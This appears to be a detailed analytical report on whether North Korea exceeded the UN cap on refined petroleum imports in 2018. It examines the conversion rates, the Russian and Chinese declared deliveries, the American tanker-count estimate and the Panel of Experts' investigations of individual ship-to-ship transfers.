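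The paper concludes that Russia and China were using the issue to keep the Secretary from ever announcing that North Korea had reached the cap. Its main evidence is a Russian statement that, without such a notification, exports of refined petroleum to North Korea were "fully in line with the requirements" of the sanctions. The statement shows that Russia saw the benefit of having no notification, but the paper also reports that the declared deliveries never reached 500,000 barrels at any conversion rate. If the Secretary counted only what they declared, Russia and China would have had little to fear from an agreed rate in 2018 or 2020. They had more reason to worry in 2019, when the declared total may have come within a few thousand barrels of triggering the order to stop. An agreed rate would also have made it easier for others to add smuggled fuel to the declared deliveries and compare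 the sum with the cap. That was probably the larger concern, since the United States had been trying to do this since 2018.

The paper also argues that the missing notification gave smugglers leeway. States must seize ships involved in prohibited deliveries, but the paper holds that petroleum exports were not formally prohibited until the Secretary gave notice. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5, which, read literally, bans unreported fuel whatever the running total.

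### The agreed rates

The Committee had still not agreed on a conversion rate by 23 December 2020, when Talmon and Dickmann-Peña published their analysis. According to the NK News article *UN declares fuel conversion rate*, it later announced official rates for five types of petroleum product and a "product basket" rate for deliveries where the supplier has not specified the type. The UN also converted the earlier Russian and Chinese reports into barrels. NK News described this as the end of four years of uncertainty, which suggests the announcement came in late 2021 or January 2022.

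This was better than the single rate the Panel had recommended, which would have overstated shipments of fuel oil and understated shipments of gasoline. It is also close to what the industry already used, BP's published table, which the Panel had cited in March 2020. One weakness is that if the basket rate is near BP's 8.0, an exporter of gasoline uses up less of the cap by leaving the product unspecified, while an exporter of fuel oil uses up less by naming it.

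The converted totals were on the Committee's website by March 2022. *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied* (Ji, 2022), a Korea Herald report, gives them as 401,054 barrels for 2018, 466,783 for 2019, 148,780 for 2020 and 91,909 for 2021. On these figures, declared deliveries passed the level for the first warning in 2018 and the second in 2019. They never reached the level for an order to stop deliveries, but in 2019 they came within 8,217 barrels of it, or about a thousand tons of fuel.

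The 2018 figure of 401,054 barrels is surprisingly high. Getting it from the 41,458.715 tons in the Panel's table would take a rate of 9.7 barrels per ton, well above the rate for gasoline. The missing Russian report for December must account for some of the difference. But to account for all of it, Russia would have had to deliver about 6,300 tons that month, even if all the additional fuel was gasoline. That is nearly 50% more than in its busiest month in the table. The two governments may also have added or corrected reports for other months, or one of the five official rates may be for a product much lighter than gasoline.

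The tonnage the Panel had in early 2019 was too low to justify a warning in 2018 at any plausible conversion rate. A warning was due on the later, higher total, but if most of the added fuel arrived in December, suppliers would have received the warning too late for it to affect that year's sales. Russia's main claim of July 2018 still holds, because the revised total of 401,054 barrels is about 99,000 below the cap.

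The total for 2021 also more than doubled. The Panel finished its work for that year on 28 January 2022 and told the UN Security Council that declared deliveries came to 7.67 per cent of the cap, or about 38,000 barrels. NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports* gives the same figure from a draft of the report. Less than two months later the website showed 91,909 barrels. China's deliveries for September 2021 alone were 41,973 barrels, more than the Panel's total for the whole year, so the Panel's count must have left out at least part of that month's amount. China was supposed to report within thirty days, so this figure was apparently about three months overdue. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña's statement that both governments "duly notified" the Committee every thirty days looks too generous, at least for later years.

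### How far the reports can be trusted

A declared delivery is good evidence that fuel went to North Korea, because Russia and China gained nothing by exaggerating deliveries under a cap that limited their own sales. The totals are therefore best treated as a minimum. Russia declared more than China in each year from 2018 to 2020, and more than twice as much in 2020, but it reported no deliveries after October of that year.

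China's crude oil reports are a reason for caution about whether the declared figures measure actual deliveries. China told the Committee that it had supplied 150,500 tons from December 2017 to February 2018, and 147,900, 108,500 and 118,100 tons in the next three quarters. The total is exactly 525,000 tons, the full crude oil allowance. China may have planned its deliveries to match the allowance, or it may have reported the permitted amount without measuring what arrived. The refined petroleum figures do not show this pattern, but the Committee had no inspectors who could check them either.

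States do not have to report months in which they deliver nothing. Russia reported such months anyway throughout 2021, while China had in the past left them blank. An empty month in the Chinese column could therefore mean that China sent no fuel, was late with its report or had decided not to report.

Chinese customs statistics offer a partial check, but China can stop publishing them. Its customs authority announced in May, June and July 2018 that it had suspended publication of monthly figures for technical reasons, while the United States was preparing and submitting its case. When figures were available, they supported China's description of its trade as mostly heavy products, though both the figures and the description came from the Chinese government. NK News' *Chinese oil exports to North Korea increase in July* found that refined petroleum exports rose to $3.5 million in July 2019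 and included no gasoline or diesel.

In early 2022 the Panel reported that it had asked China which ships carried the declared fuel deliveries, who owned and managed the ships, and where and when they loaded and unloaded. China replied that it had been notifying the Committee of its exports, that the "overwhelming majority" were products such as lubricating oil and asphalt, and that the total was extremely low. The reply, as the Panel quoted it, did not name any ships, ports or dates. Suppliers must identify the parties to each transaction when they report it, so the Committee should already have had some of the information the Panel requested.

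If China's description is accurate, the declared total is also a poor measure of North Korea's supply of vehicle fuel, because asphalt counts towards the cap barrel for barrel but cannot fuel vehicles. Products of limited use to an army may have taken up much of the Chinese share of the allowance, which would have given North Korea more reason to obtain diesel and gasoline by other means.

The suppliers' reports don't show how much fuel North Korea obtained through undeclared deliveries. In August 2020, Russia and China together declared 173 tons, according to NK News' *Petroleum exports to North Korea hit rock bottom in August*. That is at most about 1,450 barrels, roughly what the cap allows for a single day, yet fuel prices inside North Korea stayed stable. Stocks or low demand during the border closure may partly explain the stable prices. A year earlier, before the pandemic, the Panel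 told the UN Security Council that stable gasoline and diesel prices suggested there were no shortages. It also reported that foreign tankers were making undeclared deliveries directly to North Korean ports.

The missing ship names also complicated estimates of the undeclared fuel. An analyst who sees a tanker unloading at a North Korean port needs to know whether a government has already reported the cargo. Otherwise the analyst may count the same fuel twice, once from the supplier's report and once from the ship.

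## The American estimate from counting tanker port calls

The Russian and Chinese reports covered only declared fuel. To estimate the rest, American analysts counted tanker arrivals at North Korean ports and assumed that each one delivered fuel obtained at sea. They calculated how much the ships would have delivered at three levels of loading, first for the July 2018 submission and again in September. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) printed the July table in an annex to its March report, with a row for each of the 89 port calls from 1 January to 30 May, so readers can check the calculation.

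### From port calls to barrels

For each port call, the Americans multiplied three numbers:

barrels delivered = deadweight tonnage × load factor × conversion rate

Deadweight tonnage is the total weight a ship can carry, including fuel and stores. The load factor is the share of that weight that the analysts assumed the ship delivered as cargo. The Americans converted tons to barrels at 7.7 barrels per ton, whatever the product.

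The *Paek Ma*, for example, is a North Korean tanker with a deadweight of 2,250 tons. The Americans recorded it at Nampo, the main port on the west coast, once each in January, March and April and twice in May. If it delivered a third of its deadweight, each call brought in 750 tons, or 5,775 barrels. At 50 per cent, each call brought in 8,663 barrels, and at 90 per cent, 15,593. Its five calls therefore account for between 28,875 and 77,963 barrels.

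The full table covers 23 tankers, from 900 to 4,983 deadweight tons. Some called only once, while the small *Ji Song 6* called eight times in five months. The 89 calls add up to 197,349 deadweight tons, an average of 2,217 per call. The last column below comes from adding up the calls month by month.

| Share of deadweight delivered | Metric tons | Barrels | Share of the cap | Month in which the total passes the cap |
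|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 65,783 | 506,529 | 101% | May |
| 50 per cent | 98,675 | 759,794 | 152% | April |
| 90 per cent | 177,614 | 1,367,629 | 274% | March |

The highest scenario stops at 90 per cent because a tanker always needs some of its deadweight for fuel and stores. The U.S. Energy Information Administration says the shipping industry uses the same figure to convert deadweight into cargo capacity. The American document describes such tankers as "fully loaded at around 90% laden", according to *North Korea Breached UN Sanctions Cap on Refined Petroleum*, a Reuters story published by The Wire.

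News agencies differed on which American scenario was the minimum. AP used the lowest, which was 1.3 per cent over the cap, while AFP used the middle one, which was 52 per cent over. NK News, as quoted in *North Korea likely did 89 illegal ship-to-ship transfers in 2018* (Katzeff Silberstein, 2018), led with the highest. *North Korea Breached UN-Imposed Fuel Import Limits, U.S. Says* (Al-Rikabi, 2018) gave all three.

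### A margin of 6,529 barrels

The lowest scenario, which assumes each tanker delivered a third of its deadweight tonnage, exceeds the 500,000-barrel cap by 6,529 barrels. In that scenario, 29 of the 89 port calls each delivered more than 6,529 barrels, so if any one of them was not a delivery, the total would fall below the cap.

The estimate's margin over the cap also depends on rounding. The Americans headed the column "33% Laden" but divided each ship's deadweight by three. In September they apparently multiplied by 0.33 instead, and the UN Panel of Experts added a footnote to explain why the two tables didn't match. With 0.33, the July calls come to 501,464 barrels, and the margin shrinks to 1,464.

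The word "capacity" is a larger problem. According to the Panel, the United States said the total would exceed the cap if each call delivered only a third of the vessel's capacity. That is true if "capacity" means deadweight, but not if it means how much cargo the vessel can carry. If a full cargo is 90 per cent of deadweight, a third of a full cargo is 30 per cent of deadweight, and 89 deliveries of that size come to about 455,900 barrels, which is below the cap.

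The next table repeats the July calculation at other conversion rates. The last column gives the average load, as a share of deadweight, at which the 89 calls would total exactly 500,000 barrels.

| Barrels per ton | One third | 50 per cent | 90 per cent | Load needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (residual fuel oil) | 421,011 | 631,517 | 1,136,730 | 39.6% |
| 7.5 (diesel) | 493,373 | 740,059 | 1,332,106 | 33.8% |
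| 7.7 (American estimate) | 506,529 | 759,794 | 1,367,629 | 32.9% |
| 7.98 (rate reported in 2021) | 524,948 | 787,423 | 1,417,361 | 31.7% |
| 8.4 (gasoline) | 552,577 | 828,866 | 1,491,958 | 30.2% |

The lowest scenario exceeds the cap only if the rate is at least 7.60. *Black Gold* (Byrne, Byrne and colleagues, 2021), a study by the British defence institute RUSI and the American research group C4ADS, reports that the Security Council agreed on 7.98 in early 2021, apparently before the Committee published separate rates for each product. At that rate, the lowest scenario exceeds the cap by 5 per cent.

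The American rate of 7.7 barrels per ton is too high for diesel, one of the fuels that smugglers were buying in Taiwan and selling at sea. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea imports 142 tons of refined oil from China in August* converts diesel at about 7.5 barrels per ton, and Byrne and colleagues use a figure in litres that works out at 7.4. The American rate suits a mixture of diesel and a lighter fuel, such as gasoline or kerosene, but nobody had published data on the actual mixture.

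None of this affects the other two scenarios, because at 50 per cent the total passes the cap even if every tanker carried heavy fuel oil. The conversion rate matters only if the tankers were between about 30 and 40 per cent laden, so most of the dispute about the volume should have been about how full they were. The Americans may well have picked a third because it was the lowest round fraction that still cleared the cap, which was a reasonable way to show how little the tankers had to carry to exceed it. But the July table contains no evidence that the tankers were at least a third full.

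### How full the tankers were

The best available check on the estimate is a cargo that investigators later traced. On 18 May 2018 the *Paek Ma* met a Panama-flagged tanker, the *Shang Yuan Bao*, at sea. According to The Washington Times (2019), the US Treasury said that 1.7 million litres of fuel were transferred to the *Paek Ma* and later unloaded at Nampo.

This was roughly 10,700 barrels, and converting from litres needs no assumption about density. The American table lists 8,663 barrels for a *Paek Ma* call in the middle scenario and 15,593 in the highest. At the American conversion rate, the actual cargo implies a load factor of about 62 per cent. If all 89 calls had averaged that load factor, they would have delivered about 938,000 barrels.

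In *Not Under Pressure*, a paper for the Asan Institute in Seoul, Go (2020) converts the same cargo to 1,504 tons, or 67 per cent of the ship's deadweight, which assumes a fairly heavy fuel. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that a Taiwanese court found the *Shang Yuan Bao*'s owner had sent two shipments to North Korean ships that May, of 1,350 and 1,479 tonnes. These would have filled about 60 and 66 per cent of the *Paek Ma*'s deadweight, respectively. By every estimate, the ship was more than half full but not fully loaded.

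The second shipment is harder to reconcile with the table. According to Byrne and colleagues, the two transfers went to the *Paek Ma* and a tanker called the *Sae Byol*. The American table lists a *Saebyol* with a deadweight of only 1,150 tons. If this is the same ship, and it took one whole shipment, it carried at least 17 per cent more than its listed deadweight. The shipment may have gone to more than one ship, or the listed deadweight may be too low, in which case the table understates what the *Saebyol* could deliver on each of its five calls.

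Other known cargoes are less useful. In 2017 South Korea impounded a Hong Kong-flagged tanker on charges of transferring 600 tons to the *Sam Jong 2*, or 24 per cent of that ship's listed deadweight. This is below the lowest American scenario, but the *Sam Jong 2* may have taken more fuel from other suppliers before going home. Another supplier reportedly sold 7,000 tons of diesel to the *Chon Ma San*, which has a listed deadweight of 2,750 tons, so either the two ships met several times or the report is wrong.

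Go thinks that North Korean crews probably avoid completely filling their tanks at sea, because ship-to-ship transfers are dangerous. He uses an average load factor of 70 per cent, which also covers tankers that load in a foreign port and sail directly to North Korea, presumably with more on board. Byrne and colleagues favour a higher figure because their satellite images from around Nampo suggest that tankers often arrive full, judging by how low they sit in the water. However, those images are from 2020 and include large foreign tankers of a kind that hardly appears in the 2018 table.

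In September the United States sent images of three tankers at Nampo, one each from June, July and August, and described them as "fully loaded". The Americans chose which ships to show, so the images are weak evidence of the average load. But they do show that some tankers arrived full, which makes an average load as low as a third of capacity harder to believe unless many of the other arrivals were not deliveries.

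### Whether every arrival was a delivery

The July table did not give the day or berth of each call, or how low the ship sat in the water. A tanker can enter port to deliver fuel, but also to load, undergo repairs or wait for orders.

Byrne and colleagues later used a stricter test for the less detailed images in their own count. They counted a tanker only if it was at one of three exact unloading points at Nampo and was absent from the previous image, so that they would not count a stationary ship twice. The American analysts may have done something similar, but the July table doesn't include their criteria.

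A few rows may count the same cargo more than once. The *Sam Ma 2* called at Chongjin twice and Hamhung once in April, and both ports are on the east coast. The *Kum Un San 3* called at Nampo and Wonsan, on opposite sides of the peninsula, in January. These calls could be separate deliveries, but the American count would be too high if the tankers were unloading single cargoes in parts or moving fuel between North Korean ports. It would also be too high if some tankers carried fuel refined in North Korea, which has some refining capacity of its own.

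Russia could have cast doubt on dozens of the calls without refuting the claim of a breach, provided that the remaining tankers were well loaded. The load factor is an average over all 89 calls, so a call that delivered nothing only lowers it. At 90 per cent of deadweight, 33 average-sized deliveries are enough to pass the cap, and the other 56 calls could have delivered nothing. At 62 per cent, the load of the traced *Paek Ma* cargo, it takes about 48 deliveries. If the tankers were only a third full, a single mistaken call would have been enough to refute the claim.

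The Americans also assumed that the fuel came from transfers at sea. The operator of the *Shang Yuan Bao* disputed this in the case of the *Paek Ma*, telling the Panel that it had supplied no fuel and that the North Korean crew had asked for fresh water. The Taiwanese court, however, found that the cargo was oil.

Some of the other tankers may have loaded openly in Russia. In 2017 Argus Media reported that about a dozen small North Korean tankers appeared to shuttle fuel from Vladivostok to ports on the north-east coast, although few were still calling there by that summer. A year later, in *Treasury Targets Shipping Industry and Other Facilitators of North Korea*, the U.S. Treasury accused a Russian port agent of serving North Korean ships at least six times. It named the *Chon Myong 1* and the *Rye Song Gang 1*, which account for four of the calls in the American table. The Treasury gave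 no dates, so those visits may be unrelated to the four calls.

Fuel from a Russian port would still count toward the cap. Its origin affects whether the delivery was legal. It also affects the total if declared fuel is added to the estimate, because a cargo that Russia had already reported would then be counted twice.

### Adding the declared fuel

The 506,529 barrels in the lowest scenario do not include the declared deliveries. According to The Wire, Russia and China had reported some 14,000 tons for the year by mid-July, or about 108,000 barrels at 7.7 barrels per ton. Adding these brings the lowest scenario to about 614,000 barrels, which is 23 per cent above the cap rather than 1 per cent.

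Including the declared fuel makes the claim much stronger, because tankers then need an average load of only 26 per cent of deadweight to reach the cap. At an average load of one third, the total passes 500,000 barrels at any conversion rate above 6.27, which is lower than the rate for pure fuel oil. Oddly, the Americans did not present the sum this way, perhaps because they wanted to show that the smuggled fuel was enough on its own to exceed the cap.

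Correcting for double counting lowers the total, but probably not below the cap. Eighteen of the 89 calls were at east coast ports, the most likely destinations for fuel from Vladivostok. If all 18 are left out, on the assumption that those tankers carried declared Russian fuel or no imports at all, the lowest scenario drops to about 414,000 barrels. Adding the declared deliveries raises it to about 522,000, which is still over the cap. Using the conversion rate for diesel would leave the total only about 8,000 barrels over, and assuming every cargo was fuel oil would put it well under.

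The count also missed some fuel. The United States reported "at least" 89 calls, and satellites do not watch every port all the time. Byrne and colleagues say the United States counted only North Korean-flagged tankers, which would leave out all direct deliveries by foreign ships. The only obvious exception is the *Wan Heng 11*, which the table lists for two calls and which was not flying the North Korean flag when it took on fuel in April. At 4,983 tons, it was also the largest ship on the list. A few missed calls by foreign tankers of that size could outweigh several calls by small North Korean ships that were counted by mistake.

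The figures were also six weeks old when the United States submitted them on 12 July. The United States later counted 59 more deliveries between 1 June and 18 August. If these were evenly spread, about 31 had taken place by 12 July. If each tanker carried a third of the average deadweight, those deliveries would have added nearly 180,000 barrels, not counting any declared fuel. The American case was therefore probably stronger in July than the submitted figures suggested, although the Committee could judge only the evidence it had.

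| Assumption in the July estimate | How it could be wrong | Effect on the American total |
|---|---|---|
| Every call was a delivery | Repairs, waiting, one cargo split between ports | Too high |
| The cargo was refined fuel from a transfer at sea | Domestic fuel moved along the coast | Too high |
| The same | Declared fuel loaded in Russia | Too high only if the declared deliveries are added as well |
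| Listed deadweight is a fair guide to cargo | Wrong entries in ship databases | Either way |
| 7.7 barrels per ton | Mostly diesel or fuel oil | Too high |
| The same | Mostly gasoline | Too low |
| No call was missed | Foreign tankers, gaps in satellite coverage | Too low |

### The September figures

The second submission brought the count to 148 deliveries by 18 August and, unlike the July table, listed each call by date. The United States counted one call every 1.7 days from January to May and one every 1.3 days from June to mid-August.

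American officials gave three figures for the volume on the same day. Haley said it was more than 800,000 barrels and also that it was four times the annual quota, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting. The written American submission put it at "almost six times" the quota if every tanker was full. Byrne and colleagues cite a fourth figure from the Panel's report, 2.27 million barrels, which also assumes full tankers.

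The July table offers a way to compare these. If the 148 ships had the same average deadweight as the first 89, each claim implies a certain load:

| Claim for 1 January to 18 August | Barrels | Average load required |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 800,000 barrels" | 800,000 | 32% |
| 2.27 million barrels if full | 2,270,000 | 90% |
| "Four times the annual quota" | 2,000,000 | 79% |
| "Almost six times" if full | Nearly 3,000,000 | More than 110% |

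Haley's two figures are compatible. The first is close to what the tankers would have delivered if they were a third full, and the second looks like a best guess, assuming most were nearly full. She did not explain why the United States believed most were nearly full. The figure of 2.27 million barrels is also compatible, since it is almost exactly what 148 average tankers would deliver at 90 per cent full.

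The tanker data do not support the figure of "almost six times" the cap. Full tankers would have delivered about four and a half times the cap, and even cargoes equal to the ships' entire deadweight would have brought the total to only about five times. To reach nearly six, the 59 new arrivals would have needed an average deadweight of more than 3,500 tons, and only one ship in the July table was that big. The most likely explanation is a careless mistake in the text of the submission, which was meant to remove any remaining doubts. The mistake made no difference to whether North Korea had passed the cap.

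Hot Air's *A "massive" spike in oil smuggling has eased the economic pressure* (2018) gives a different estimate of 800,000 to 1.4 million barrels for the 148 deliveries and attributes the count to spy agencies. The upper figure is well below Haley's but close to the top scenario from July, which covered only 89 calls, so someone may have combined the old maximum with the new count.

In March 2019 OFAC reported at least 263 deliveries for all of 2018, which would total 3.78 million barrels if the tankers were full. That is about 14,400 barrels per delivery, slightly less than the 15,400 in the July table. The new total is further evidence against the claim of "almost six times", which would leave fewer than 900,000 barrels for the last 115 deliveries of the year, about half as much per ship as at any other time.

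The full-year count is much stronger evidence than the July count that North Korea exceeded the cap. For smuggled fuel alone to exceed it, tankers making the 89 calls in the July count had to deliver an average of a third of their deadweight. With 263 calls over the full year, an average of 12 or 13 per cent was enough, equivalent to 35 full cargoes. But OFAC published the full-year figure more than two months after the 2018 allowance had expired.

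## Satellite images and the Panel's investigations

The United States counted every tanker arrival in North Korea as a delivery of fuel loaded at sea. In September 2018 it sent the Committee images to support this for a few of the 148 arrivals it had counted by then. The UN Panel of Experts was meanwhile investigating individual shipments, and in one case it learned exactly how much fuel was transferred.

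### The buoys at Nampo

The UN Security Council published the text of the American submission with the Panel's March 2019 report. The Americans sent an image of the oil terminals at Nampo and pictures of three North Korean tankers there: the *Mu Bong 1* on 16 June, the *Yu Jong 2* on 21 July and the *An San 1* on 17 August. All three were at offloading buoys in the Taedong River. The list of attachments labels all three tankers as the *Mu Bong 1*, apparently another mistake in compiling the document.

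An offloading buoy lets a tanker unload without a pier. Mooring buoys hold the ship in place while its crew connects a hose to the offloading buoy, and an underwater pipeline carries the fuel ashore. On land, the Americans identified storage tanks, pumps, a rail transfer point and a filling station for tanker trucks. Other tankers waited at anchor to unload.

A ship's position at one of these buoys is much stronger evidence than its arrival in port, because a ship has little reason to tie up to a fuel pipeline except to pump something through it. Fuel could in principle flow into the tanker, for delivery to another North Korean port. The Americans described all three ships as fully loaded, which fits a tanker that has just arrived with fuel or one that has just taken it on. A second image of the same ship riding higher in the water would have shown which way the fuel was moving. Still, a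 country that depends on imported oil has far more reason to unload tankers at its main west coast port than to fill them.

### Three voyages out and back

A single picture taken in port or at sea cannot show both where the cargo came from and where it went, so the Americans added three sequences of images, which they called storyboards. Each follows a North Korean tanker out of port, to a meeting with a foreign supply ship and back to a North Korean port. The *Paek Ma* and the *Myong Ryu 1* both met the Panama-flagged *Shang Yuan Bao*, and the *Mu Bong 1* met the *Xing Ming Yang 888*, which sailed under the flag of Sierra Leone.

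These are the best images in the American case, but they cover only two suppliers and 2 per cent of the deliveries the United States had counted. The United States also chose which voyages to show. The sequences prove that North Korean tankers were making such trips, which few governments doubted by then, but they are weak evidence that the other 145 arrivals followed the same pattern.

The companies behind the supply ships also disputed what the ships had transferred. Jui Zong, the Taiwanese operator that claimed to have given the *Paek Ma* only water, called the transfer "a big misunderstanding". The Hong Kong manager of the *Xing Ming Yang 888* gave the same explanation. Photographs of a hose can't disprove this, but the circumstances make it hard to believe. Before the transfer in May, the *Shang Yuan Bao*'s crew covered the ship's name on the bow and stern and switched off its AIS, the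 transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity and position. They would have had little reason to do either if they were only giving away drinking water.

The Panel reminded the manager of the *Xing Ming Yang 888* that the Security Council had banned all ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels. Because the ban covers any goods, a clear image of the two ships connected is enough to prove a violation. Showing that the transfer used up any of North Korea's petroleum allowance also requires evidence of what the ship delivered and how much.

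In October 2018 the Committee put the *Shang Yuan Bao* on the sanctions list on the grounds that it had likely transferred oil to the *Paek Ma* on 18 May and the *Myong Ryu 1* on 2 June, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Blacklists Two Executives for Alleged Oil Trade with North Korea*. Russia and China did not block the listing, although less than four weeks earlier Russia had demanded a full investigation before the Committee stopped any fuel sales.

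The US Treasury did not give its figure of 1.7 million litres for the *Paek Ma*'s cargo until August 2019, fifteen months after the transfer. The Washington Times reported that the Treasury also accused the businessmen behind the sale of falsely declaring the Philippines as the destination. In the official notice, OFAC (2019) linked the ship to Jui Zong, the company that had told the Panel about the drinking water.

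### Two months of transfers in the East China Sea

On 30 November 2018, a government that the Panel did not name gave it images of further transfers, taken between 2 June and 9 August. They showed at least six North Korean tankers, some of them making transfers on consecutive days. Three of the transfers involved larger foreign ships: the *Shang Yuan Bao*, the *Xing Ming Yang 888* and the *New Regent*. In several others, the other ship was a small vessel that could not be identified.

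Small boats of this kind do not need an IMO number, the permanent number that identifies a ship's hull even when its name, owner or flag changes. An investigator who cannot identify a boat cannot write to its owner or request its sales records. The small boats also make it harder to estimate quantities from images. A North Korean tanker that meets suppliers on consecutive days is probably filling up in stages, so one photographed transfer may be only part of its load. Counting each transfer as a delivery would overstate the number of deliveries and understate their size.

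In November a government, possibly the same one, told the Panel that North Korea was using about 23 tankers and that six of them made half of the transfers. Those six made 34 of the 89 port calls (38 per cent) in the American table for January to May. The two figures may cover different periods, but one would expect this gap if the busiest ships took on fuel from several suppliers before going home.

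North Korean tankers may also have supplied each other. The Panel reported that the *Chon Ma San* received fuel from the *Myong Ryu 1* on 4 June, two days after the *Myong Ryu 1* had met the *Shang Yuan Bao*. If the fuel came from the *Shang Yuan Bao* and both tankers then called at Nampo, the American method would have counted part of it twice. The error would be small in this case, because the *Myong Ryu 1* was the smallest ship in the July table. The Panel seems to have been unsure of the ship's nationality, since it called the *Myong Ryu 1* North Korean in its main text and "of unknown nationality" in an annex.

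Crews disguised some North Korean tankers, which made them harder to identify. On 29 June, the *An San 1* carried out a transfer as the "Hope Sea" of Freetown, Sierra Leone. Other crews built fake cargo hatches out of wood and canvas to make their tankers look like ordinary freighters. Analysts could not rely on the name painted on a ship, so they had to compare its hull and deck with earlier pictures.

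### The *Yuk Tung*'s 57,623 barrels

On 28 October 2018 the tanker *Ocean Explorer* transferred 57,623.491 barrels of petroleum products, worth $5,730,886 (about $99 a barrel), to the *Yuk Tung*, a ship already on the UN sanctions list. The transfer amounted to 11.5 per cent of the annual cap. It equalled about ten average deliveries in the lowest American scenario and was two-thirds more than the largest ship in the July table could have carried.

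The Committee banned the *Yuk Tung* from ports in March 2018, after it supplied a North Korean tanker in January. The ban should have made it hard for the ship to buy fuel from anyone. By May 2018 at the latest, the ship was broadcasting a false identity, using the name *Maika* and the IMO number of the *Hika*, which was then at anchor more than 7,000 miles away in the Gulf of Guinea. The *Yuk Tung* and the *Hika* were sister ships built in the same year, so they looked alike. The *Yuk Tung*'s crew removed the letters "YT" from the funnel and painted the false name and number on the stern, and someone obtained a false registration certificate from Equatorial Guinea.

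The Panel exposed the disguise by combining AIS tracks with ship radar, shipping databases and scrapping records. The real *Hika* sailed to Bangladesh, where shipbreakers beached it on 9 October. When the *Ocean Explorer* met the *Yuk Tung* nineteen days later, the *Yuk Tung* was using the identification number of a ship that was already being scrapped, and nobody in the trade had noticed. Investigators often treat a silent AIS transmitter as a warning sign, but the *Yuk Tung* had kept transmitting.

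Tracking data could show which ships had met, but the sellers provided the quantity. Hin Leong, which the Panel described as the region's leading oil trader, had agreed to supply Yuantai Fuel Trading, another Singapore company. Yuantai was dealing with people who claimed to represent Golden Luxury, a company registered in Belize with an address in a Taiwanese shipyard. Golden Luxury named a building materials firm in the United Arab Emirates as its customer. Hin Leong and Yuantai both cooperated fully, and Yuantai provided financial records that the Panel could verify independently. A figure with three decimal places almost certainly comes from commercial records like these.

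The Panel was lucky that the seller was Hin Leong. American and Singaporean banks had handled the payments and a British company had insured one of the ships, so there were records outside the smugglers' control. Hin Leong also had a large legitimate business to protect. A government reported the transfer on 11 November, and by 10 December the company had told the Panel in writing that it was withdrawing its ships from the East China Sea. In most other cases the Panel wrote to shell companies and learned nothing useful. The owner, operator and manager of the *New Regent* never replied, and neither did Sierra Leone when the Panel asked about the *Xing Ming Yang 888*. Brokers arranged many deals over the messaging app WeChat, sometimes exchanging only coordinates. In one case, a photograph of the last four digits on a Chinese banknote was used to identify the receiving ship.

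Even for this cargo, whose quantity was the best documented of the year, the records did not show where the fuel ended up. Golden Luxury did not answer the Panel's letter, and nobody could show that the fuel had gone to the supposed customer in the Emirates. Hin Leong had sold it "free on board", which in this market means that the seller's responsibility ends when the fuel is transferred to the other ship. The Panel had urged Hin Leong in May to require proof of final delivery, but the company had not done so. In its account of the case, the Panel did not describe the *Yuk Tung* unloading in North Korea or passing the cargo to a North Korean tanker. North Korea is still by far the most likely destination, given the ship's history and the effort that went into the disguise.

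### The two sets of accusations against the *Patriot*

The Russian tanker *Patriot*, Haley's main example in the September debate, was accused of making transfers in January and April 2018. The Panel had an image of the April transfer, made to the *Wan Heng 11* in daylight on 10 April. Both ships' AIS transmitters appeared to be off. The *Patriot*'s came back on later that day and reported a change in draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, which indicated that the ship had discharged cargo. The Panel gave no quantity, and a draught report is a poor way to estimate one because the crew enters it by hand.

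The complicated status of the *Wan Heng 11* helped Russia's defence. Belize had removed the ship from its register in February, but it still sometimes transmitted as a Belizean ship, including around the time of the April transfer. Its Chinese owner told the Panel that it had leased the ship out, had cancelled the lease when it learned of the sanctions violation and could not get the ship back. The ship switched to the North Korean flag only in June, so the ban on transfers with North Korean vessels did not cover the April transfer.

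The Panel also cleared the *Patriot* under paragraph 5 of resolution 2397, with little explanation. That paragraph bans indirect as well as direct supply, and the fuel went to a ship that the Committee had put on its sanctions list eleven days earlier. The Panel may have lacked evidence that the Russian side knew where the fuel was going. Whether the *Patriot* violated the resolution does not affect how much fuel North Korea received.

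OFAC (2018) blocked the *Patriot* on 21 August and linked it to two companies, Gudzon Shipping and Primorye Maritime Logistics. According to Marine Link, the Treasury said that the ship had transferred 1,500 tons of oil to the *Chong Rim 2* and 2,000 tons to the *Chon Ma San*, for a bank controlled by North Korea's ruling party. A government told the Panel that the transfers took place in mid-January, but the Panel received no images.

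Russia told the Panel in September that Gudzon had handed the *Patriot* over to Primorye in July 2017 under a bareboat charter, a lease without crew, and so could not have ordered any transfers in January. The passage that the Panel quoted from this reply neither confirmed nor denied that the transfers had taken place. The Panel considered the two companies affiliated. It wrote to them in June and November to ask which brokers had been involved, but had received no reply by the time it reported.

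TradeWinds gives the *Patriot*'s deadweight as 7,758 tons, so it could have carried both of the cargoes reported by the Treasury at once. The *Chon Ma San*'s share would have filled 73 per cent of its own deadweight. The *Saebyol*, also called the *Chong Rim 2*, supposedly received 1,500 tons, but the July table lists its deadweight as 1,150 tons. This is a further sign that the table's figure is too low.

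The table below sets out what investigators had for each transfer when the Panel finished its report at the start of February 2019.

| Transfer in 2018 | Evidence of contact at sea | Evidence of arrival in North Korea | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patriot* to *Chong Rim 2* and *Chon Ma San*, January | A government's report, no images | Port calls in the July table | 3,500 tons, according to the US Treasury |
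| *Patriot* to *Wan Heng 11*, 10 April | Image | Image at Nampo | Unknown |
| *Shang Yuan Bao* to *Paek Ma*, 18 May | Images | American image sequence | Unknown until August 2019 |
| *Shang Yuan Bao* to *Myong Ryu 1*, 2 June | Images | American image sequence | Unknown |
| *Xing Ming Yang 888* to *Mu Bong 1* | Images | American image sequence | Unknown |
| *Ocean Explorer* to *Yuk Tung*, 28 October | Image | None described | 57,623 barrels, from the sellers |

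Nobody had yet published the quantity of fuel in the cases where images showed both the transfer and the arrival. Images identified the ships and showed that they had met, and a sequence of images could show where the North Korean tanker went next. How low a tanker sat in the water also gave a rough idea of its load. Investigators needed records or witnesses to establish the type of fuel and the number of barrels.

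### "Definitive evidence"

The Panel wrote in February 2019 that it lacked "the definitive evidence" of a breach, but in the summary of the same report it wrote that North Korea had made the latest sanctions ineffective "by flouting the caps" on petroleum products and crude oil.

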